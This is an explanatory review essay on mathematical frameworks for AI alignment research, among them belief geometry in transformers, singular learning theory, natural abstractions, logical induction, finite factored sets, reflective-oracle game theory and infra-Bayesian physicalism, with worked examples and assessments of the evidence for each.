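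The paper's most interesting result came from adding noise. If some tokens are replaced at random, tracking the processes separately loses information, and the logarithm no longer splits into a sum. The network still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, it later expanded to recover the lost information. An optimal predictor would not need to lose information and then recover it, so the finding is about how networks learn, which the theory of optimal prediction leaves open.

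### From invented processes to language models

All these experiments used processes that the researchers had invented, and nobody can write down the hidden process behind English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) instead added a hidden variable to ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million parameters on the text alone.

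A linear readout of this network accounted for 49% of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew everything about the setup, compared with 41% for a control network whose training text jumped between the eight directions at random. Most of the readout's success therefore came from information about the current direction, and only the remaining 8 points came from information about how the direction tends to change. The arrangement of the eight directions inside the network was more striking, because the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight items on a ring. In both control networks, the true order did not stand out.

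Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, for groups of features arranged as triangles or tetrahedra. The theory couldn't predict which hidden variables to expect in this model. Levinson found 13 candidate groups. If a triangle encodes a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of the three control groups did.

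One of the five also scored highest when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner of the triangle and checked whether its writing changed to match. This candidate seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. But it scored 0.42, while a control group scored as high as 0.36. It had also passed the prediction test only near the corners, and a belief should matter most in the interior, where the model is unsure. Levinson couldn't run this steering test on the two candidates that passed the prediction test in both regions, because an AI judge couldn't reliably recognise what their corners stood for. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

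Representations in larger models may not form flat triangles either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.2 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and found that the model's internal estimates of the distribution's parameters lay on curved surfaces. Pushing the model's activations in a straight line moved them off the surface and caused unintended changes. This is useful to anyone who steers models this way, but it came from examining a model, not from computational mechanics. Shai describes the computational mechanics research programme as a bet that could still fail to be useful at scale.

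### Measuring how flat a solution is

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss is lowest at $w=0$. If the loss rises like $w^2$, it stays below 0.0001 for values of $w$ between −0.01 and 0.01. If it rises like $w^4$, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like

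$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for $w^2$, 1/4 for $w^4$, and 0 for a parameter that has no effect. With two parameters that matter only through their sum, so that the loss is $(u+v)^2$, the coefficient is still 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

Watanabe proved that this number controls what a Bayesian learner comes to believe. After $n$ examples, the learner favours the region of parameters with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

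$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example at the best point in the region. If two solutions have the same loss and coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4, the learner will favour the flatter one by a factor of about 32 after a million examples. If one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 but a coefficient that is higher by 10, the learner prefers the flatter solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples, and then switches. The theory therefore suggests that learning should proceed in stages, from simple, rough solutions to complicated, accurate ones.

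Mathematicians can calculate the learning coefficient exactly only for fairly simple models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss with two parameters. For many three-layer networks, mathematicians have only upper bounds, which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) calculated the coefficient at certain special points of networks built from polynomials, where it is half the number of parameters that remain after allowing for symmetries.

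Researchers estimate the coefficient for real networks by sampling, using a method devised by Edmund Lau and colleagues. They take many small random steps around the trained parameters, favouring low loss, and average how much the loss rises. If they draw values of $w$ in proportion to $e^{-\tau K(w)}$, where $K$ is the rise in loss and $\tau$ is a large number, the average of $\tau K$ is 1/2 when $K=w^2$ and 1/4 when $K=w^4$, which are the correct coefficients.

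### What the coefficient has detected

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the estimate while small transformers trained and found that its changes lined up with stages in what the networks had learned. The paper calls this preliminary evidence of a link. Jesse Hoogland, who works on the theory, told Filan (*Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, 2024) that a version of the measurement for single components had led to a circuit in a language model that nobody had identified before. That is an external result, because people who study the insides of networks wanted to know about such circuits independently of the theory.

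Much of the other evidence comes from explaining things researchers had already seen. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, which researchers had reported several years earlier. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. *Patterning* (2026) instead uses the theory to choose training data that leads a network towards a particular kind of solution. This is a riskier use of the theory because researchers have to predict how a change in the data will affect the network, and the prediction could be wrong.

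The most demanding check, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026), studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public snapshots from its training. The paper first identified which of the model's 144 components help it match brackets, by removing each one's output and seeing what changed. It then measured how tightly the task constrained each component's parameters.

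Ji and colleagues found a serious fault in the usual estimates. At this scale, the random steps moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer stayed near the trained model. Restricting the steps to stay closer made the result depend only on how tight the restriction was. The researchers therefore accepted only steps that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

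Within that region, almost nothing in the measurement was special to singular learning theory. The loss rose almost exactly like $w^2$ in every direction that mattered, and the correction for fourth powers was typically 0.03% of the estimate. What remained was

$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{s\,\mu_i}{1+s\,\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is how sharply the loss curves in direction $i$ and $s$ sets the scale. Each steep direction counts for nearly 1/2 and each flat one for nearly 0. This is half the "effective number of parameters" that the physicist David MacKay had used in 1992. Singular learning theory concerns the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the data unlimited, and it may describe that limit perfectly well. But in this experiment an older and simpler theory would have produced nearly the same numbers.

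When Ji and colleagues removed components from the final model, those with higher estimates tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. When a component's curvature changed during training, its importance tended to change too, but this was mostly a trend shared by the whole model.

Researchers already use these tools on models of moderate size. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures susceptibilities, which show how a component of a model responds to small shifts in the training data. It covers Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using as many as 40 high-end chips at once. Ji and colleagues cite applications to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. The reward model is the most relevant to alignment, since developers use reward models to teach other models which answers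 people prefer.

### Skalse's objection

Singular learning theory was attractive mainly because it might explain why networks generalise when they have enough parameters to memorise their training data instead. The proposed explanation was that learners favour low learning coefficients, meaning that many nearby parameter settings do almost the same thing, and that low coefficients belong to simple functions, which generalise well. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse disputed the link between low coefficients and simple functions, because the coefficient depends on how the model turns parameters into functions.

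A model with one parameter is enough to show the problem. Let

$$f_w(x)=(1-w^2)\,x^2.$$

At $w=0$ this is the curve $x^2$, and nearby the squared error grows like $w^4$, so the coefficient is 1/4. At $w=1$ this is the zero function, and the error grows like $(w-1)^2$, so the coefficient is 1/2. By this measure, $x^2$ is simpler than the zero function. Skalse's own example, a family of polynomials with 15 parameters, doesn't quite work, because every polynomial in it has a coefficient of 5/2. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure about that example either, but agreed that others with the required property exist.

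Murfet replied that he thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how any model with too many parameters can generalise at all. But he accepted that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about, because a good explanation would have to involve something specific to neural networks. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductions to the theory had misled people, and that he had met researchers who thought it had already explained why neural networks generalise. He now saw its value in explaining sudden changes during training, and Skalse thought it might well help there.

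Other commenters defended the coefficient as a measure of complexity because it describes what is easy for a given network to learn, regardless of what people consider simple. That is reasonable, but it still has to be shown that what is easy for networks to learn also tends to be true of the world. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out another difficulty. The theory's formulas are exact only with unlimited data, and in a model with very many parameters, the errors with any realistic amount of data could be enormous.

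### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstractions programme claims that the world largely determines which concepts a learner forms, and this claim has the most direct bearing on alignment. *Convergence of abstractions* explains that people's values are about things like pain and freedom, so an AI needs sufficiently similar concepts to act on those values. This should be easier to achieve if the programme's claim is true.

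Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about natural latents, which are concepts that account for everything separate pieces of data have in common and can be worked out from any one of them. Suppose two notebooks each record 1,000 flips of the same bent coin. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent, because someone who knows it learns nothing about one notebook from the other, and either notebook alone is enough to work it out to within about three percentage points.

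Suppose Alice thinks in terms of a natural latent, while Bob makes the same predictions using another variable that also accounts for everything the notebooks share. Once Bob's variable is known, the notebooks are independent, but Alice's variable can still be read off from either one. Two independent sources can always give the same answer only if that answer never varies, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Alice's concept can therefore be translated into Bob's terms. Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents* that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee.

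The exact version is close to older work. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner studied the largest variable that can be determined from either of two sources alone, and in 1975 Aaron Wyner studied variables that account for everything two sources share. Wentworth and Lorell add to this work by applying it to translation between minds and showing that the guarantee still holds when there are small errors.

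The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network will represent a natural latent explicitly. Bob could memorise the first notebook, for example. The bias could then be calculated from what he had stored, but someone looking inside his head would not find it there as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents directly, but they offer this only as an intuition. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and even then they would have to work out which of their concepts correspond.

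Some evidence from networks also supports this. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same belief geometry in transformers and in two older kinds of network that read their input one token at a time. Shai and colleagues found that separate tracking of the five processes carried over to these older networks only partly, and less clearly as the networks got larger. Jerpelea's ring fits too, since it came from the data and did not appear when the data lacked it.

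But these networks all trained on the same task with the same objective, so it isn't surprising that they found similar solutions. It is harder to say whether a person and an AI with very different experience would share a concept such as harm. The conjecture was published before these experiments, but "many of the same concepts" is too vague for any of them to have refuted it. A better test would train different networks on data that has a known natural latent, along with other details that are equally useful for prediction but that only one part of the data reveals. The test would then check whether the networks all single out the natural latent.

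### What the other frameworks lacked

Computational mechanics has the best record of the three because it is less general. Researchers assumed a particular training objective and hidden process, which gave them a specific shape or number to look for. Categorical deep learning is meant to describe every architecture, but knowing how a network's parts connect isn't enough to predict what it will represent after training. DOTS can likewise describe a network as a system with inputs and outputs, but this description doesn't imply anything about the network's contents.

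It also helped that the experiments needed little compute. The network in the 2026 contest had four layers, and a wrong prediction would have shown up quickly. In his review, Shai credits the exchange between theory and experiment, and complains that theorists and experimenters in the field too rarely talk to each other. Computational mechanics was 35 years old when he and his collaborators tested it on a transformer. That gives some support to people who ask for patience with abstract mathematics, although physicists had been applying the theory to other systems in the meantime.

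The same specificity limits the theory's use for safety. Researchers could use it to work out what to look for because they had written the hidden process themselves. An evaluator who wants to know whether a large model is tracking, say, the chance that it is being tested has no such process to start from. This is why Levinson had to search for shapes and then guess what they meant.

Infra-Bayesianism has not had a comparable test, partly because developers don't usually train networks to do well in the worst case that some law permits. Researchers could run a small test by training a network against an adversary restricted by a known law, in a problem where good play requires remembering what might have happened as well as what did. They could then calculate the a-measures that the player should keep according to the theory, and use the same linear regression to look for them inside the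 network.

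## Have frameworks without practical algorithms settled conceptual questions?

Some frameworks describe ideal reasoners that nobody expects to find inside a trained network or to run on a computer. Their defenders value them for clarifying concepts. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), a talk transcript, Scott Garrabrant said he works on aligning advanced AI by trying to become less confused about intelligence, optimisation and agency.

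Turing's definition of computation sets a demanding standard for frameworks without practical algorithms, because it answered a question mathematicians already had. Logical induction, finite factored sets, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesian physicalism also started from questions that people could ask without the framework.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number above 2. Before 1994, mathematicians had plenty of evidence for it but no proof. They could reasonably be fairly confident of it, though less confident than they were that 1 + 1 = 2. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Fermat's last theorem follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, so anyone certain of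 those axioms should have been certain of the theorem too, even without a proof.

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950. Over the following decades, philosophers and mathematicians listed properties that a good reasoner's probabilities should have. For example, the reasoner should give a 10% chance that an unknown digit of π is 7. If two claims contradict each other, their probabilities should add up to at most one, even before anyone can check either claim. But they did not agree on what would count as a solution. *Logical Induction* proposed one condition that implies many of these properties, and proved that a program can satisfy it.

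The program's probabilities are prices in the stock market described earlier, where a share in a true statement pays a dollar. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and every later share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The market satisfies the condition if no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits this way while its possible losses stay limited.

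Traders can profit without knowing what a statement means. If a share in a conjecture costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents, buying both costs 80 cents and pays a dollar whichever is true. If no trader can exploit the market, such gaps must eventually close. The market must also learn patterns before anyone proves them. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches a dollar, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to find until much later.

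To set its prices, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combination makes almost no profit. Such prices exist because traders must change how much they buy gradually as the price changes. For example, a trader who could buy the statement "this statement costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents, and sell it at any other price, would always profit. A trader who has to switch gradually from buying to selling will trade nothing at some price in between, and the program can set that price. The same rule lets the program hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which is difficult because statements that refer to themselves can lead to paradoxes.

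A computer could carry out every step, but the program searches through all efficient strategies by brute force. Nobody can calculate in general how long the program will take to become confident of a theorem, because such a calculation could be used to decide which statements have proofs, which Turing showed to be impossible. The researchers call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly, though its central idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalising complicated ones is common in machine learning.

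Logical induction also left open whether an agent can reason sensibly about actions it won't take. An agent choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a program, it will take only one of them, so considering the other means reasoning about something logically impossible. A logical inductor may do this sensibly before it works out which action the agent will take, but nobody had proved that it would.

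Other theorists have used the idea. Appel and Kosoy's learner for robust bandits, described earlier, forms its predictions with a betting market of this kind. That is a good sign, though Kosoy was hardly an outsider, since she had been a research associate at MIRI, where the theory began.

### Which variable came first?

Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs lets researchers infer some causes from statistics. They draw variables as points and causes as arrows, then rule out graphs that conflict with the independences in the data. Garrabrant has called this "cheating", because someone has to choose the variables first. For example, if a doctor has misidentified a symptom, more data about that symptom may not reveal the mistake.

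Garrabrant had already worked on a similar problem about agents in 2020, when he introduced Cartesian frames, which are tables that divide a world into an agent and everything else. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways the rest of the world could be, and each cell is an outcome. For example, the rows might be taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, and the columns rain or sunshine. The agent can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't ensure sunshine. People can draw many such tables for the same world, which lets them compare different boundaries between agent and environment. According to Topos Institute, Stuart Armstrong gave a talk connecting these frames to his own work on models at the 2021 meeting of category theorists and AI safety researchers.

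Finite factored sets extend this idea by splitting a set of outcomes into any number of independent factors. They can sometimes show which of two variables came first. Suppose an archive has two copies of a long telegraph message in zeros and ones, one as the operator sent it and one as it arrived, but the labels are missing. For every 100 positions, the copies compare like this:

| | Y is 0 | Y is 1 |
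|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 63 | 7 |
| X is 1 | 3 | 27 |

Let $D$ be X XOR Y, which is 1 where the copies differ and 0 where they agree. The copies differ in 7 of the 70 positions where X is 0 and in 3 of the 30 where X is 1. Both rates are 10%, so X is independent of $D$. But the copies differ in about 5% of the positions where Y is 0 and about 21% where Y is 1, so Y is not independent of $D$. Garrabrant's method therefore implies that X came first and is the message as sent. A causal graph with only X and Y can't show this, because an arrow in either direction fits the table.

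To see why the method works, write $H(X)$ for the set of independent factors that X depends on, which Garrabrant calls its history. The argument has four steps:

1. X and $D$ are independent, so $H(X)$ and $H(D)$ have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and $D$ can work out X, so every factor in $H(X)$ is in $H(Y)$ or $H(D)$. It can't be in $H(D)$, so it is in $H(Y)$.
3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out $D$, so by the same reasoning every factor in $H(D)$ is in $H(Y)$.
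4. $D$ varies, so $H(D)$ contains at least one factor. That factor is in $H(Y)$ but not in $H(X)$.

Y therefore depends on everything that X depends on, and on something else as well:

$$H(X)\subsetneq H(Y).$$

Garrabrant defines "X is before Y" to mean this. In the example, X depends only on what the operator sent, while Y also depends on the noise in the line.

The first step assumes that the independence is not a coincidence, which can be a serious problem. Suppose X records whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Each is true of half the population, and whenever two yes-or-no variables are each true exactly half the time, both are independent of whether they differ. The argument would then put height before age and age before height. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "structural independence"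 to distinguish independences that are not coincidences from those that are. Two fair coins are each independent of whether they match, but not if both are slightly biased. The coins are independent of each other whatever their biases, so only that independence is structural. A researcher with real data still has to judge which independences are coincidences.

The method can also fail to give an answer. If the telegraph line turned ones into zeros more often than zeros into ones, the errors would depend on the message sent, and the argument would not apply. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an earlier method that used this kind of independence to infer causation between two binary variables, so the telegraph example is not entirely new. Their theory, however, covers any finite number of variables with finitely many values.

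The theory also handles variables that determine one another. Suppose a researcher studies the energies of all the particles in a gas, the gas's temperature, and the reading on a slightly unreliable thermometer. Once the researcher knows the temperature, the energies give no further information about the reading. Once they know all the energies, the temperature adds nothing either, because they can calculate it. But the reading still depends on both the energies and the temperature. No causal graph of these three variables can represent all of this, because under Pearl's rule for inferring independences from a graph, the first two facts would imply that the reading is independent of the energies and the temperature.

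Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables depend on separate factors exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. They prove a corresponding result for independence given a third variable. This generalises a central theorem about causal graphs to variables that determine one another. It is an external result because other researchers were already trying to extend causal graphs to such variables.

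Researchers who study the insides of neural networks are the most likely to use finite factored sets for AI. A network's detailed activity determines any simpler quantity calculated from it, just as the particles in a gas determine its temperature. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in this application but do not develop it. Researchers would also need usable algorithms. A set with 8 outcomes has 1,681 factorisations, and a set with 12 has more than 13 million. The correct model may also distinguish possibilities that the data do not. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* leaves open whether any program could always decide if a particular time order follows from a list of independences.

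### Players who try to predict each other

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game while trying to learn each other's strategies. They proved that if each player gives the other's actual strategy some probability from the start, the players come to predict each other well and end up close to an equilibrium. This condition leads to the grain-of-truth problem described at the beginning, because a player's best strategy may be one that the opponent never considered.

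A small class of strategies can easily meet the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. That strategy belongs to the same class, so two such players can have accurate beliefs about each other.

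Larger classes are much harder. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they don't. Alice considers the class of all strategies that a program could follow, and she has a deterministic program that learns to predict every one of them. Bob can run a copy of her program and always show the opposite of the side it picks. Alice then loses every round to a strategy that her program was supposed to learn to predict, so no such program can exist. If Alice does have a best strategy against the whole class, no program can carry it out, so Bob leaves it out if he also considers only strategies that a program could follow.

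Reflective oracles, the idealised devices that Kusum used in the theorem about partial laws, avoid this contradiction. A player can ask whether a program will show heads with a probability above, say, one half. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if it is exactly one half. If the oracle always told Bob that Alice would show heads, he would show tails. Alice could learn this from the oracle and show tails too, which would make the answer false. The only consistent outcome is for both players to show heads exactly half the time. Game theorists recommend the same strategy, but neither player set out to randomise.

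Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle could produce, and showed that such a program could also follow the best strategy for an agent with suitable beliefs about these environments. The class can therefore include environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

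Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They acknowledge that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original version. It had concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game and who use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. The 2025 paper constructs a class of strategies that contains every strategy a program can follow, along with the best strategies for players with any reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to an equilibrium. Players who don't know the game also come close to one if they use Thompson sampling.

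They call this "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". But in October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak cited that paper as recent progress and wrote that the problem "remains open". Both statements can be true if they refer to different problems. Kosoy and Pathak require a solution to have a "general and natural" class of strategies. They don't explain why the oracle-based class falls short, but the rest of their paper is about learners that run in polynomial time, and the oracle-based players do not. Those players' strategies are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can never determine how close it is.

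Another possible objection is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. More than one oracle can satisfy the definition, and players who used different ones could again misjudge each other. This would be a problem for AI systems from different companies, which have no obvious way to agree on one. An equilibrium is also not always a good outcome, since the players in a prisoner's dilemma reach one when they both defect.

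### An agent that looks for itself in the world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The hypotheses of an agent like AIXI describe only its own inputs, so a theory of physics also needs rules for translating particles and fields into what the agent's camera shows. These rules are very complicated, which undermines the agent's preference for simple theories.

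On AXRP in 2022, Kosoy gave the example of a robot whose camera is covered when someone throws a towel over it. The robot might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because nothing in physics gives that camera a special role. But for an agent whose theories describe only its camera's input, "all the pixels are black" is a simple condition, so the hypothesis seems only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics.

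A physicalist agent describes the world from the outside and then looks for itself in that description. Each of its hypotheses covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the world is running a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, a calculator is running a multiplication program because its screen would show another number if the product were different. The agent knows its own program, so it can apply the same test to itself. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it checks whether the world would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand instead of the right. If so, the world must be running the program with a red room as its input.

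This attempt to answer the question has definite consequences. The agent cares only about which programs the world runs and what they output, so it values a simulation of a happy person as much as an actual happy person. It also doesn't care how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy defends this indifference to copies by asking whether a computer that performs every calculation twice, to guard against errors, is running one copy of an AI or two. The theory doesn't have to settle that question, which has no obvious answer, because the number of copies makes no difference to the agent.

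The most troubling consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never prefer that a program not run. This is why, as Matolcsi complained, it can't treat anything as worse than nothing. The principle follows from how the agent handles ignorance. However detailed its description of the world, a finer one might reveal more programs running, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. It judges each option by the worst case, and in the worst case a program it would dislike is running anyway, so it has no reason to try to prevent that program.

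Most people want to prevent the suffering they know about, even though they can't rule out undetected suffering elsewhere, such as in unknown people inside subatomic particles. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and every solution Kosoy knew of meant accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. By then, Kosoy had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new ones, and still thought the theory was the best guess about how an agent should reason from inside the world. The conflict also matters for Kosoy's larger agenda because the proposed alignment design, Physicalist Superimitation, is meant to act on what its user values.

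The theory also lacked a theorem showing that it was useful for learning. In the theory's simplest form, the agent couldn't learn from its memories, because someone might be simulating it with false ones. Kosoy and Appel dealt with this by having the agent ignore the consequences of what it would do in such a simulation. They expected, but had not proved, that the agent would then do nearly as well as one that knew from the start which world it was in, provided it could find out by a harmless experiment. Because of that condition, the guarantee would not cover the irreversible mistakes that concern Kosoy most.

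Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the results of any one measurement, but not joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together. Kosoy proposed treating the missing probabilities as Knightian uncertainty, and by 2022 had sketched an argument that a physicalist agent would then make the usual quantum predictions. A full proof would be useful evidence that the theory can handle a world it wasn't designed around, but it wouldn't bring the agent's values any closer to ours.

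### Answered, made precise or replaced

Some of the original questions now have answers, which hold whether or not the frameworks are useful for AI. A program can assign mathematical statements probabilities that become consistent in the long run and often anticipate proofs. If players share an oracle, a class of strategies can include every strategy a program can carry out and still contain best replies to its own members. Researchers can also tell which variables are independent whatever the probabilities, even when some variables determine others.

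Logical induction gives a precise form to the broader question of how to reason well with limited time, but not one that an evaluator could use. Its condition concerns only the long run, so a logical inductor would remain one if its prices were changed on finitely many days. It could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a million years and still satisfy the condition, provided it recovered afterwards. No finite set of tests could therefore show that an AI system satisfies the condition or fails it.

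Finite factored sets replace part of the question about time with a question about influence. Two coins tossed a century apart have no order in Garrabrant's sense, because neither result depends on the factors behind the other. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what could have influenced what, but less so for someone who wants to know what happened first. The change in Kosoy's physicalism is more serious. People who ask how an AI could care about the world have in mind things like pain and freedom. The theory instead explains how an AI could care about which programs run, and it doesn't allow the AI to want some of them to stop.

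Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits also replace the grain-of-truth problem with a different one, because their learner only needs to have considered a law that its opponent obeys. This approach gives up the accurate mutual prediction that Kalai and Lehrer wanted, but it yields an algorithm that a computer could run.
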